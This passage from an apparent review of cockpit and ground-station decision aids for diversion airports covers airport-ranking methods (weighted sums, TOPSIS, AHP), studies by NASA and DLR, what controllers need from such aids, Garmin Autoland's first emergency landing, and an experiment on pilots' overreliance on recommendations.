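Here i stands for the airport, j for the factor and m for the number of airports. Next, it multiplies each result by the factor weight, so vᵢⱼ = wⱼrᵢⱼ. Then it measures the straight-line distance from each airport to the ideal one (S⁺) and to the worst one (S⁻), treating every factor as a dimension. For the ideal airport, whose values are vⱼ⁺, the distance is:

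Sᵢ⁺ = √((vᵢ₁ − v₁⁺)² + … + (vᵢₙ − vₙ⁺)²)

The distance to the worst airport follows in the same way. The final score is:

Cᵢ = Sᵢ⁻ / (Sᵢ⁺ + Sᵢ⁻)

The TOPSIS score is 1 for an airport that matches the ideal and 0 for one that matches the worst. In the example, TOPSIS ranks the airports in the same order as the weighted sum, but the gaps between their scores differ.

| Airport | TOPSIS, equal weights | TOPSIS, urgent medical weights |
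|---|---|---|
| A | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.61 | 0.30 |

A pilot can follow a weighted sum by looking at what each factor adds, but the squares and roots in TOPSIS are hard to follow in the cockpit. A pilot may also read a displayed "0.70" as a 70% chance of something, when it only describes a position between two hypothetical airports. TOPSIS doesn't solve the short-runway problem either, because A still leads in the urgent case even if its stop margin scores 0. Paul and colleagues' prototype used filters and red runway markings to handle limits separately from the ranking.

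The prototype gave equal weight to five factors: stop margin, fuel on arrival, distance, crosswind and forecast storm clouds. Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how the designer divides up the facts. A more distant airport usually means less fuel on arrival, so nearness counts nearly twice. If the designer had split the weather into four factors, weather would have dominated the ranking. When a display shows "all factors equal", pilots also need to see the list of factors.

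### Letting the operator set the weights

Many of NASA's pilots gave runway length more weight than the ELP did, and some who asked why the closest airport wasn't ranked first apparently expected distance to count for more. The version of the ACFP that Sadler and colleagues tested could not account for such differences because it had no weights that operators could change. Its main factors covered the route, approach and landing, along with the population under the approach path.

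Operators need at least a way to tell the aid why the flight is diverting. A sick passenger, a failed hydraulic system and a closed destination call for different weights, and the aid cannot detect a sick passenger from the aircraft's instruments. Operators may also want to adjust the weights to suit their own preferences or details of the situation that no preset covers.

NASA built both into a later version of its ground station. The project studied human-autonomy teaming, in which a person and an automated system work on a task together and each can inform and influence the other. Brandt and colleagues started with three principles: the operator and the aid should exchange information about goals and reasons, the aid should show its reasoning, and the operator should direct who does what.

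The operator began by choosing one of 13 "plays", which were prepared plans for events such as a medical emergency. This started the ACFP with preset weights and opened a checklist, with the operator's tasks in white and the automated tasks in blue. The display showed the weights at the top and a table of the recommended airports below, with a row for each factor. If the operator thought arrival time mattered more than medical facilities, they could change the weights and run the search again to see whether the recommendation changed.

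According to Brandt and colleagues' slides, pilots had found the planner's numerical output misleading, so the team changed the table to describe the factors in plain English. The table also gave distances in nautical miles instead of scores. An operator can check "trauma centre, 3 nautical miles" against a chart, unlike a score of 0.9.

### What six operators thought of it

Four dispatchers and two airline pilots tried the station. The dispatchers had a median of 11 years' experience, and each pilot had flown more than 10,000 hours. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant worked through two 50-minute scenarios, one with the new features and one without. The researchers varied which version came first. In each scenario, participants followed up to 30 aircraft at once and had to divert about six, for reasons such as bad weather, an open cargo door or a critically ill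 passenger.

The version without the new features still ranked the airports and opened a window with the airport's weather broadcast, runway information and reasons for the recommendation. The comparison therefore shows what people thought of adding the table of factors, the adjustable weights and the electronic checklist together to a tool that already gave some explanation.

After each scenario, the operators rated the ACFP on a scale from 1 to 9.

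| Statement | Without the new features | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that the diversions they chose were appropriate | 6.33 | 7.83 |
| Confident that the recommended diversions were appropriate | 5.33 | 6.67 |
| The recommended diversions were acceptable | 5.33 | 6.67 |
| Would rely on the recommendation without hesitation | 5.17 | 5.67 |
| Would rely on it for a very hard task with little time | 7.33 | 8.00 |

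All five averages rose, but only the first difference was statistically significant. With six people and five comparisons, that is weak evidence, and greater confidence does not necessarily mean better choices.

The operators' opinions were much clearer. All six preferred the station with the new features. On average, they rated the weights 8.33 for usefulness in making decisions and 7.83 for improving the aid's handling of unusual situations. One liked having "control to change weights". Another called the table wonderful and said no dispatcher would be "comfortable with making a decision without knowing why".

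The operators were less enthusiastic about the recommendations themselves. When asked whether these generally matched what they would have recommended, they gave an average rating of 5.83, with wide disagreement. One said the ACFP still "needs some TLC to be trusted". Adjustable weights may appeal partly because people who disagree with a ranking can change it without abandoning the tool.

Adjustable weights also bring problems. According to the slides, operators didn't always understand the goal of a play, and an operator who picks the wrong play gets the wrong weights. Some events, such as a heart attack on a flight that is short of fuel, fit two plays. An operator who already favours an airport can also adjust the weights until it comes first, then treat the result as independent support. In the example, lowering the weight for time from 60% to 48% is enough to put C first. Showing the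 preset order beside the adjusted one would make this harder to overlook. Pilots can also use the same control to change the criteria and see whether a recommendation holds.

Few people can assign exact weights offhand. With the mathematician Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process, they compare two factors at a time instead. Suppose a pilot judges time to be twice as important as medical care, medical care twice as important as weather, and time four times as important as weather. For each factor, the method multiplies its three comparisons (including 1 for the comparison with itself) and takes the cube root. This gives 2 for time, 1 for medical care and 0.5 for weather. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14.

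The method also reveals contradictions. If the pilot had called weather more important than time, the three answers would have been inconsistent. But seven factors require 21 comparisons, and repeating them for 13 types of event would take 273. Djartov considers such methods impractical in an emergency. An airline could do the work in advance, but the weights would then reflect the views of whoever it asked.

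### How pilots ranked airports in DLR's survey

Researchers can infer weights from pilots' choices instead of asking pilots for them. DLR ran an online survey in October and November 2022 with 46 participants from one of its mailing lists. The survey asked whether participants held a current rating for the Airbus A320 family, which was required to take part. *Wings of Wisdom*, by Djartov, Papenfuß and Wies, describes the survey and an early attempt to train a model on it.

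In each of 12 scenarios, the participants ranked three airports. The aircraft was a full A320 with no faults, at its maximum landing weight of 64.5 tonnes, and the survey did not give a reason for the diversion. The airports had two-letter codes instead of names, so that nobody could choose one out of familiarity. The participants saw seven factors for each airport: distance from the original destination, expected landing performance on the runway surface, stop margin, crosswind, tailwind, remaining fuel and number of runways. The values were set close to safety limits so that every choice involved a trade-off.

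The researchers scored each airport by adding the number of first places, half the number of second places and a third of the number of third places. An airport that 20 people put first, 12 second and 9 third would get 20 + 6 + 3 = 29. The researchers then calculated how strongly each factor correlated with this score within each scenario and averaged the results.

| Factor | Average correlation with pilots' preference |
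|---|---|
| Stop margin | 0.94 |
| Landing performance on the runway surface | 0.72 |
| Remaining fuel | 0.62 |
| Distance from the original destination | 0.38 |
| Tailwind | −0.34 |
| Crosswind | −0.50 |

Using these figures as weights would be a mistake. Each scenario's correlation rests on only three airports, and three points often fall close to a line by chance. The correlation between pilots' preferences and distance from the passengers' destination is positive, probably because the more distant airports in these scenarios had other advantages, such as better runways. An aid that used this figure as a weight would favour distant airports even when they lacked those advantages.

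The participants also disagreed with one another. Most scenarios had a clear favourite, but in two the first and second choices were close. Averaging such answers can produce priorities that few of the pilots hold.

### Models trained on the survey

Twelve scenarios are far too few to train a model, so for the early attempt the researchers combined the 36 airports from the survey into 988 new groups of three. The model chose the "right" airport a little under 60% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

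Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026), in *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, used the same survey to calculate scores for all 7,140 possible groups of three airports (36 × 35 × 34 / 6). No pilot ranked these groups. For each one, a procedure found the most similar of the 12 original scenarios and calculated the new airports' scores from those that pilots had given in that scenario. Each original airport's score was weighted by 1/d², where d is the distance between its values and the new airport's, so more similar airports counted more.

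The researchers then trained three models on 70% of the cases, tuned them on another 10%, and tested them on the remaining 20%. Two of the models consist of rules for choosing an airport based on the conditions. The third is a neural network, whose reasoning is hard to inspect.

| Model | Accuracy | How readable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with curved boundaries | 86.3% | Hard to read, though the rules are open to inspection |
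| Neural network | 82.2% | No readable rules |
| Rules with a lower and upper limit for each factor | 78.3% | Easiest to read |

The readable rules work like a checklist. Under one rule, the choice might be the first airport if its stop margin is between 400 and 900 metres, its crosswind is between 0 and 12 knots, and all the other values are within their own ranges. With seven factors for each of three airports, and a lower and upper limit for each factor, a rule can have 42 limits, which is long, but a pilot can check any line of it.

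Each of the more accurate rules defines a stretched and tilted oval region in all 21 dimensions, given by (x − μ)ᵀA⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ 1. Here x holds the 21 values, μ is the centre of the region, and A is a matrix that sets its shape and direction. The matrix can have 231 different entries, so with the centre, one rule can take 252 numbers. The rule can therefore account for a strong crosswind mattering more when the stop margin is small, but nobody can see that by reading the numbers. Quintero Guzman and colleagues acknowledge that these rules are difficult to interpret, but still consider them, with additional means of explanation, the best compromise for DLR's advisory system. They leave testing with pilots to future work.

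An accuracy score of 86.3% means that the model picked the same airport as the labelling procedure in 86.3% of the test cases. It doesn't measure how often pilots would agree with the model or whether its choices are safe. Each of the 36 airports appears in 595 of the 7,140 groups, so practically every airport in the test had also appeared in training. Accuracy rose from under 60% to 86.3% without any additional answers from pilots.

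The curved rules are eight percentage points better than the readable ones at reproducing labels that a formula extrapolated from 12 scenarios. No one has checked whether they are also better at predicting what a pilot would choose at a real airport. Until someone does, the eight-point difference is a poor reason to prefer rules that pilots can't follow.

### Whose priorities should count

The captain, the airline and the regulator could each claim the right to set the weights. The captain is responsible for the flight and knows things the software doesn't. The airline pays for the diversion and has to look after the passengers. Djartov cites estimates by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, that diverting an intercontinental flight costs €7,000 to €77,200. The regulator answers to the public, including the people under the approach path.

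In Djartov's method, airlines, manufacturers, designers, airport managers and crews help define the scoring function during development, and the pilots on the flight receive the result. He notes that the two groups need different explanations: developers want to see how the score reflects expert knowledge in general, while pilots want to know why it favours a particular airport now. Pilots who did not help set the weights also need to know who set them.

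Suppose the airline in the example prefers C because it has a base there, and the designers reserve 20% of the total weight for this preference. The other weights shrink to four-fifths of their urgent medical values. A's score falls from 0.72 to 0.576, while C's becomes 0.456 + 0.2 = 0.656, which puts C first only because of the airline's base. If the display then lists C's good weather, long runway and excellent hospital, every statement is true, but the pilot may mistake a commercial recommendation for a medical one.

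The three claims are easier to reconcile if they aren't all combined into one number. Regulators and manufacturers mostly set limits, such as the final reserve fuel or the maximum crosswind, and the score can treat them as limits. The airline can agree presets for each type of diversion with its pilots in advance, when there is time to debate them. Its commercial preferences can appear on a separate line. The pilot can then change the weights for the flight at hand. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, takes a similar position on AI in general. It wants systems to leave pilots room to manoeuvre and decide, and to produce traceable output.

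Pilots' preferences can be wrong, even if pilots make the final decision. In DLR's survey, stop margin had by far the strongest link with pilots' choices, which may have been sensible in scenarios near the safety limits. But crews in NASA's simulator also favoured long runways, and that preference sometimes led to fatal simulated crashes. A model trained on such choices learns the preference but not when it stops being useful. The survey data can't correct this because nobody flew the approaches, so no crashes were recorded.

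Asking pilots to state their priorities may not solve this. Djartov cites research suggesting that people describe how they think they should have weighed the criteria, not how they did. In another experiment he cites, people choosing a mobile phone plan described their weighting accurately. But people choose phone plans often and soon find out if they chose badly. Most pilots have too few emergency diversions to learn from the results, and Djartov doubts that their experience covers every kind of emergency.

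He therefore prefers to have experts write down limits and penalties, which others can inspect and dispute, instead of having a model imitate the experts' choices. This makes errors easier to find but doesn't prevent them, because the same pilots might set the required stop margin too high. A designer could test for this error by showing pilots two airports with ample runway, one with a longer runway and the other with a better wind. If most choose the longer runway, the designer knows before training begins that the model should not copy them on this point.

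## What controllers and dispatchers supply and need

Even well-chosen weights can't make a ranking account for facts that only people on the ground know. An airport may have stopped accepting diverted flights, or the runway with the best wind may not be in use. The 12 pilots in the 2014 experiment wanted "inputs and opinions" from both air traffic control and dispatch. Their request may partly reflect the set-up, since Ho and colleagues point out that the pilots had no access to dispatch or other sources they would normally use. But real crews can be cut off from the airline too, as on Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378.

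### Input and opinion

Input is information that an aid could use directly, such as the runways in use, the current wait for arriving aircraft or the number of free parking stands. An opinion is a judgement. For example, a controller who has just watched three aircraft go around at one airport may think another airport would be better, without being able to quantify the difference.

In the United States, controllers have instructions for giving such opinions. They work under an order from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control. Under the FAA's *Chapter 10. Emergencies*, they provide help that is consistent with the pilot's requests, but recommend an alternative if they believe it would be more beneficial. The FAA's *Section 2. Emergency Assistance* lists what they should consider before recommending an airport:

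- remaining fuel in relation to distance
- weather
- conditions at the airport
- the status of radio navigation aids
- the type of aircraft
- the pilot's qualifications
- whether controllers can guide the aircraft there

The last two are missing from the published lists of factors for NASA's planners. Controllers also have to combine these considerations with any automated information about emergency airports, so that information does not replace their judgement.

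A dispatcher's opinion is most valuable when it draws on information the crew and the aid don't have, such as the airline's plans for the passengers. *Evaluation of operating procedures for single pilot incapacitation* (Martins, Lieb and colleagues) describes a simulation in which a pilot on the ground had to land an airliner remotely and asked the airline's operations centre about suitable airports. The centre had the same weather and airport information as the pilot. Advice like this can catch a mistake in the pilot's reasoning, but an incorrect weather report will mislead both the pilot and the centre.

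Traffic can change which airport ranks highest. Suppose an aircraft would reach the nearest airport with 45 minutes of fuel above its final reserve, and controllers there expect arrivals to wait 30 minutes. That wait would leave the crew only 15 minutes of fuel above the reserve for a second attempt, while an airport 20 minutes further away with no queue would leave 25. But if the crew declares an emergency, controllers will give the flight priority and most of the wait may disappear. The aid therefore needs to show whether its figures assume priority.

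### Showing the source, the age and the gaps

An aid could display such input beside each airport, with its source and age. The values here are invented.

| Item | What the display could show |
|---|---|
| Runway in use | 27, from ATIS, 12 min old |
| Closures | Runway 18/36 closed until 18:00, from NOTAM, checked 5 min ago |
| Wait for arrivals | 30 min without priority, from approach control, 4 min old |
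| Airline's view | Prefers this airport, from dispatcher, 35 min old |
| Room for more diverted flights | Not known, not requested |

Each item needs its own time limit, after which the display marks it as out of date, because some items stay valid longer than others. A notice about building work may hold for weeks, while an estimate of the wait can be useless after ten minutes if a storm has just closed a large airport nearby. The airline's preference may also predate the latest problem.

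An empty field is ambiguous. If nothing appears beside "wait for arrivals", there may be no wait, nobody may have asked, or the controller may not have replied yet. The entries "no delay reported", "not requested" and "requested 14:10, no reply" would distinguish these cases.

The ranking also has to account for missing input. If the aid treats an unknown wait as zero, an airport that nobody has asked about will score better than an otherwise equal one with a reported wait of ten minutes. With a line such as "ranking assumes no wait at Pueblo", the crew would at least know to ask about the wait there.

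Questions take up the time of a controller who may be handling several diversions at once, so it makes sense for the crew to ask only about the two or three airports they are seriously considering. An aid could help by pointing out which missing answer might change the airports' ranking.

### What controllers ask of an aircraft in trouble

Crews don't always volunteer what is wrong, as on Flight 3378, so controllers have to ask. Under the FAA's order, controllers need at least the aircraft's identification and type, the nature of the emergency and what the pilot wants to do. They start helping as soon as they have enough information to act on, then get whatever else they need from the pilot or the airline.

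An aid could supply much of this.

| What controllers obtain | When | What an aid could send |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identification and type | At once | Both, automatically |
| Nature of the emergency | At once | A fault the aircraft has detected, or what the crew has entered |
| Pilot's intentions | At once | Airport and runway, once the crew has accepted them |
| Fuel remaining, as time | Afterwards, if needed | Minutes left at the current fuel consumption |
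| Number of people on board | Afterwards, if needed | The number from the airline's records |
| Emergency equipment on board | Afterwards, if needed | A stored list |

If the crew reports an illness, controllers also ask how many people are affected and whether the crew wants medical services to meet the aircraft. An aid can't detect either, so someone would still have to enter or report them.

As on the pilot's display, the fuel figure has to show whether it includes the final reserve. A controller who mistakes usable minutes for total fuel will think the situation is more urgent than it is. Mistaking total fuel for usable minutes is more dangerous, because the situation will seem less urgent than it is.

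The aid should send the crew's intentions to controllers only after the crew has decided. If it sent its top recommendation straight away, controllers might start moving traffic for an airport that the crew then rejected.

### What controllers have said in studies

No published study appears to have asked controllers what they need to know about an automated ranking of diversion airports. The closest evidence comes from European research on airliners with a single pilot who becomes incapacitated. That research covers how controllers would handle the flight but includes little about choosing the airport.

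Martins and colleagues tested the SAFELAND project's concept with five Swedish controllers and five airline pilots. Each controller worked through two cases, one near Düsseldorf and one over Hungary. In both, a pilot at a ground station took control of the aircraft, declared an emergency and talked to the controller by radio. The controllers found their role clear and the workload acceptable. One said there was "very little difference from what we do on a daily basis".

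That is not surprising, since the controllers were still talking to a pilot and using today's procedures. The conditions were also easy, with good weather, no other failures, and an unusually quiet radio because the controllers directed all the other aircraft by text message. Martins and colleagues did not test a late go-around or a change of destination, but list both for further work.

Some of the controllers still wanted more on their screens. They suggested coloured labels to show the type of operation, and wanted the aircraft to automatically send information such as its remaining fuel and the number of people on board, both of which are also on the FAA's list. This is the most direct evidence of what controllers would like an aircraft to send them, but it comes from only some of a group of five.

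The pilots at the ground station instead wanted the distance and flying time to each airport, and more information about the incapacitated pilot's health. Two criticised the automation's lack of transparency and explainability. None of the controllers seems to have raised this, perhaps because they did not have to work with the automation.

In a second project, SOLO, the aircraft flies itself to an airport and announces what it is doing. Airbus leads the project, and German and Spanish teams ran simulations with controllers at the end of 2025. The international controllers' federation (IFATCA) sits on the project's advisory board and discusses the work in *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026).

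The controllers in these simulations built a good shared understanding of the situation from the automated radio messages. But IFATCA considers the simulations unrealistically "perfect" and expects workload to be higher in practice. It also doubts whether controllers would do as well if the incapacitation came as a surprise.

Much of the discussion was about time. The German team stopped other traffic from using the runway when the aircraft was 25 nautical miles from landing, and the Spanish team suggested 50. At an average of 180 knots, the aircraft covers 25 miles in about 8 minutes and 50 miles in about 17. If an aircraft normally lands every two minutes, the runway would turn away about four aircraft at 25 miles and about eight at 50. A controller who receives an accurate landing time can keep the runway open longer.

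The advisory board also discussed a separate transponder code for pilot incapacitation, with a highlighted label on the controller's screen. The transponder identifies an aircraft to radar, and the general emergency code, 7700, does not indicate what is wrong. Adding a code and label might be hard to reconcile with the project's aims. According to *Single pilOt Line Operations*, a summary on CORDIS, the EU's research website, a major constraint is to keep changes to controllers' tools and procedures to the minimum necessary.

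Controllers can't question an automated voice. When IFATCA asked whether the aircraft could repeat a message at a controller's request, the project's managers replied that they had not considered this because the aircraft would repeat the information several times anyway. Controllers would have to get further details from the airline's ground staff, through a supervisor. Controllers in the Spanish simulations did not support the concept without these ground staff, but some worried that getting information this way would be slow and prone to error.

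The controllers asked where the aircraft would go, when it would turn and land, and how it would behave. There are no reports of them asking why the software chose a particular airport, but researchers don't seem to have raised the question with them. Research on other kinds of advice is only weak evidence of what they need. Sadler and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which transparency had no effect on trust in automated advisories for resolving traffic conflicts, but keeping two aircraft apart is a very different task from judging a diversion.

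### What Garmin Autoland announces

If the pilot of a small aircraft can't land it, Garmin's Emergency Autoland chooses an airport, notifies controllers of its choice, and lands the aircraft. Unlike a decision aid, it doesn't need anyone's approval, although a pilot can switch it off at any time. By mid-2024, more than 800 new aircraft had it, according to *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a UK Civil Aviation Authority safety notice for controllers and pilots.

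A passenger can start Autoland by pressing a marked button. Autoland can also start by itself, for example after a loss of cabin pressure or a long period without pilot action. The system then gives passengers spoken and written instructions. It sets the transponder to 7700 and ranks airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the remaining fuel range if that is shorter.

Autoland's first radio message is a mayday call that gives the aircraft's registration and reports that an emergency landing system is active. Once it has picked an airport, it transmits a second message with the words "pilot incapacitation", the aircraft's distance and direction from the airport, the runway and the minutes until landing. It repeats its landing plan every five minutes on the emergency frequency, and every 90 seconds on the airport's own frequency once the aircraft is close. After landing, it reports that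 the aircraft is disabled on the runway.

The automated messages give the FAA's minimum information except for the aircraft type. They also leave out the fuel and the number of people on board. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020) warned controllers that they might not get all the required information and that the aircraft might not answer. Passengers can talk to controllers through the system and could fill some of the gaps, but their calls go out on the emergency frequency. According to IFATCA, controllers in many sectors don't have to monitor that frequency or can't hear it. The automated messages also pause while a passenger is talking and for at least 30 seconds afterwards.

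Autoland does not give its reasons for choosing an airport. Controllers can't change the choice, so they have little use for the reasons, but they need to know what the system has not checked. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, Autoland does not account for other aircraft, may choose a runway that is not in use, and will not go around if something is blocking the runway. It may also stop on the runway and shut down its engines. A controller who knows this can clear the runway, warn other pilots and expect the runway to be blocked after the landing.

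Some of these limits depend on the software version. In 2020, the FAA wrote that the system did not consider closed runways. Newer versions read digital NOTAMs and avoid airports that are clearly listed as closed, but not every aircraft has one, and the radio messages don't include the version. Official and professional advice also conflicts on whether Autoland responds to the collision-avoidance system, which tells pilots on converging flight paths to climb or descend. The Civil Aviation Authority states that it will not, but IFATCA writes that the aircraft can comply. Until someone resolves this, a controller would be wise to assume that the aircraft won't respond.

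Autoland lacks traffic information and compensates partly by avoiding busy airports. It is unlikely to choose one with more than 15 million passengers a year. This rule needs no input from controllers, but it can exclude a large airport with a free runway and a hospital nearby.

It also gives controllers very little time. After activation, the aircraft normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds before turning, which is about two nautical miles at 300 knots. In the SOLO simulations, the aircraft instead followed what IFATCA calls the common segment, apparently a stretch of route that controllers already expected, for seven minutes in cruise or three near the airport. At 300 knots, that is 35 or 15 nautical miles.

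### The first emergency landing

On 20 December 2025, Autoland landed a Beechcraft King Air B200 at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reports that Garmin confirmed this was the system's first use outside tests and demonstrations. However, IFATCA describes an earlier flight, to Austin in September 2024, on which Autoland engaged twice, for ten seconds each time, after something hit the aircraft. The pilot landed that aircraft.

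The King Air had left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. According to the operator's statement, which Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025) summarises, the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The aircraft automatically began an emergency descent, and the pilots let Autoland take over.

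Controllers heard a pilot report the loss of pressure before the automated messages began, according to View from the Wing's *Pilot Became Incapacitated*, a travel blogger's account of the radio recordings. The synthetic voice then repeatedly announced "pilot incapacitation" and the minutes remaining until a landing on runway 30. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports the FAA's statement that the pilot had lost communication with controllers.

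The tower controller had to act without knowing whether anyone on board could hear. In *KingAir Autoland at KBJC due to pilot incapacitation*, a post on a forum for air traffic recordings, Rick describes the controller moving other aircraft out of the way and telling their pilots about the King Air. The controller also cleared it to land, starting with the words "if you can hear me". The aircraft landed at 2:19 p.m., about 19 minutes after its transponder began sending the emergency code.

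The automated messages gave the controllers what they needed to clear the traffic, but wrongly stated the cause as "pilot incapacitation". Both pilots were conscious, and early news reports repeated the mistake. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that after an emergency descent, Autoland checks whether the pilot responds and activates if there is no input. Incapacitation was therefore a guess about the reason for the lack of input, and "no input from pilot" would have described what the system detected.

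Here the guess did little harm, because controllers would have cleared the runway either way. But under the UK notice, controllers and airport staff should assume a medical emergency whenever Autoland is active, so a wrong assumption about the cause can also affect which help is waiting. A diversion aid that sends controllers the nature of an emergency should separate what it has measured from what it has inferred, and let the crew correct what it sends.

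### One diversion, three jobs

No study seems to have tested the same explanation with pilots, dispatchers and controllers, so any account of how their needs differ has to rely on their tasks and on separate studies.

A pilot has one aircraft and has to decide whether to accept the suggested airport. To decide, the pilot needs the aircraft's margins in its present condition, the reasons for the ranking, and a comparison with the next-best option.

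A dispatcher has many aircraft and first has to notice which one needs help. The four dispatchers and two pilots in NASA's teaming study also had to warn crews who had strayed from their route, were heading for bad weather or had not acted on a cockpit alert. They liked the automatic notifications but thought there were too many. Brandt and colleagues noted that "airlines hate diverts" and that the station should help operators avoid them. An explanation for a dispatcher may therefore have to cover why the flight can't continue before it compares airports.

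Time spent searching for information also matters more when there are many aircraft to handle. In a study by Sadler and colleagues, pilots who handled six diversions at once most often asked for fewer menus. Many wanted the weather at all nearby airports always displayed, and the charts for the recommended airport to open with the recommendation. A dispatcher also needs to see the diversions together, because an aid that evaluates each flight separately could recommend the same runway for all six. Each recommendation might look sound by itself, and the dispatcher might not notice the conflict until the aircraft arrived.

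A controller is responsible for the traffic around the aircraft and needs far less about the choice itself. For a flight with jammed flaps, the three might read:

| Reader | Message |
|---|---|
| Pilot | Pueblo, 31 min. Stop margin 420 m with flaps jammed, wet runway. Next best: Cheyenne, 44 min, margin 600 m |
| Dispatcher | Flaps jammed, can't continue to Denver. Crew considering Pueblo. Two other flights already diverting there |
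| Controller | Flaps jammed, landing Pueblo in 31 min. Fast approach, may stop on runway. Fuel 75 min including reserve, 154 people on board |

The controller's message would go out only after the crew chose Pueblo. If the crew later switched to Cheyenne, all three messages would have to change together, or the controller would hold a runway for an aircraft that was no longer coming. Autoland transmits a new message if it changes its runway, and a shared diversion aid would need to do the same.

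## When the support appears and how it is laid out

Even on an ordinary flight, pilots prepare for a possible diversion by following the weather around them and keeping in mind where they could land. An aid that appears only in an emergency doesn't help with this preparation and starts by giving the crew an answer. Zhang and colleagues proposed continuous support, but the pilots they interviewed saw it only in a demonstration. *Beyond Recommendations* describes an experiment in which pilots used continuous support to decide where to land.

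### Four versions of the same aid

Thirty-two professional pilots from four German airlines took part, 30 of them first officers. Their median experience was 2,500 flying hours. Each pilot sat alone at a desktop Airbus A320 simulator, with the aid on a tablet beside it.

Every version of the aid had a map, a table with one row per airport, and a box with the original weather reports and NOTAMs for the selected airport. Pilots could sort the table by tapping a column heading. Eight pilots used each version.

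| Version | In normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Plain table, shortest flying time first |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Table in order of the aid's rating, up to three airports recommended, problems marked in colour |
| Continuous support | Table with general problems marked in colour | Marks adjusted to the emergency, shortest flying time first, no recommendation |
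| Both | As for continuous support | As for recommendations |

A yellow mark meant a value barely met the aid's criterion, and a red one meant it fell short. In normal flight, the aid marked problems that would matter in any diversion, such as a wet runway. When the pilot selected a type of emergency, the aid adjusted the marks and put a black border around new ones. The recommendations came from a weighted sum that the researchers had tuned by hand.

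All the pilots worked through the same three cases in the same order. In the first, an engine failed during the climb from Geneva towards London. The researchers designed this case so that the aid's top choice, Paris Charles de Gaulle, would be a good one and pilots would begin to trust the aid. The second case was the heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the third was the closure of Hamburg. Thirty pilots chose Charles de Gaulle in the first case and 31 chose Casablanca in the second, so only the third shows whether the versions led to different choices.

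### The Hamburg closure

A power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before a flight from Sharm El Sheikh was due to land there. The researchers took this case from the interviewed pilot who had avoided Hanover because of the traffic, and Hanover did fill up in the real event.

The aid recommended Hanover first. Hanover is the usual alternate for Hamburg and has good ground connections for passengers, but the aid had no information about traffic. The researchers had also made the weather at airports along the route, such as Berlin, slightly worse but still workable, so that Hanover would look better at first glance.

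Pilots could ask controllers or the airline anything they would ask on a real flight. If they brought up traffic, the researchers told them that Hanover was running out of room. So the pilots who chose Hanover were the ones who had not considered traffic.

| Number of pilots, out of eight | No AI | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without regard to traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
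| Chose Berlin | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Chose another airport | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The researchers counted every choice of Hanover in the first row as overreliance. The increase in overreliance compared with the version with no AI was statistically significant only for the version that gave recommendations alone.

The version with no AI looks less impressive in light of the last row. Two of the pilots using it avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer, and didn't mention traffic. They avoided the problem without noticing it, perhaps helped by a table that listed the nearest airports first. Judged by how many pilots mentioned traffic, both kinds of support together were as good as no AI, and continuous support alone was only slightly better than recommendations alone.

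The researchers had told all the pilots that the aid considered only what was in the table. Traffic was not in the table, yet six of the eight pilots who received recommendations alone overlooked it. The general warning apparently did little to remind them that the aid left out traffic, and none of the versions repeated the warning beside the recommendation.

### Reasoning forward and backward

*Beyond Recommendations* attributes these results to the direction of the pilots' reasoning. Pilots who reason forward start from the situation, work out which airports would suit it and then look at what the aid suggests. Those who reason backward start from the recommended airport and look for reasons to accept or reject it.

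In the Hamburg case, a pilot reasoning forward might think that since Hamburg has closed, everyone bound for it needs another airport, and many will choose Hanover. A pilot reasoning backward asks whether anything is wrong with Hanover and checks its runway, weather and fuel figures in the table. These are all fine, but even a careful check can miss the traffic because the table has no column for it.

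The researchers expected recommendations to encourage backward reasoning and continuous support to encourage forward reasoning. To test this, they had the pilots think aloud and analysed the recordings of all 96 decisions.

Several patterns fit the theory. After the engine failure, all eight pilots who had only recommendations started with the recommended airports, while those with continuous support tended to generate their own options. In the medical case, many pilots who had used the aid in normal flight already had a plan, such as going to Casablanca if something urgent happened. Pilots with both kinds of support could treat the recommendation as confirmation of that plan. Those who had only recommendations were more likely to start with the recommended airport and look for reasons against it.

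In the Hamburg case, eight pilots received recommendations alone. Three of them set the recommendations aside and thought the problem through themselves, and two of those three considered the traffic. The five who started from the recommendations all chose Hanover. But the pilots decided for themselves whether to ignore the recommendations, so those who did may have been more sceptical to begin with.

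Other results are harder to explain this way. Half the pilots with continuous support chose Hanover, although they had no recommendation to reason backward from. In the same case, pilots with both kinds of support used the recommendations much as pilots with recommendations alone did. The recordings therefore don't show why three pilots in one group and six in the other chose Hanover.

Pilots can also start with the first airport on the list without reasoning backward. In the medical case, pilots with continuous support alone could look only at the first row, which was the nearest airport. Checking the nearest airport first is sensible in an urgent diversion, with or without an aid.

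An older study gives the theory some support. *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid* (Watts, Christmann and colleagues, 2012) summarised research on flight-planning software that worked in three ways. Users could sketch a route and get feedback on it, set constraints for the software to meet in finding a route, or receive a finished proposal. Users explored more options when the software generated routes, but they were biased towards those routes.

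### When preparation helps

Continuous support helped most when the emergency matched what the pilots had prepared for. After the engine failed, they spent several minutes securing it, and the aircraft moved so far in that time that they had to work out their options again. In the Hamburg case, most pilots had prepared for an urgent landing, but they needed a convenient airport near the destination.

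An aid could help pilots recover from such interruptions by showing what has changed since they last looked. For example, it might show that Lyon was the nearest suitable airport ten minutes ago but no longer is. The researchers concluded that continuous support needs to work better when pilots are interrupted, but they did not test a remedy.

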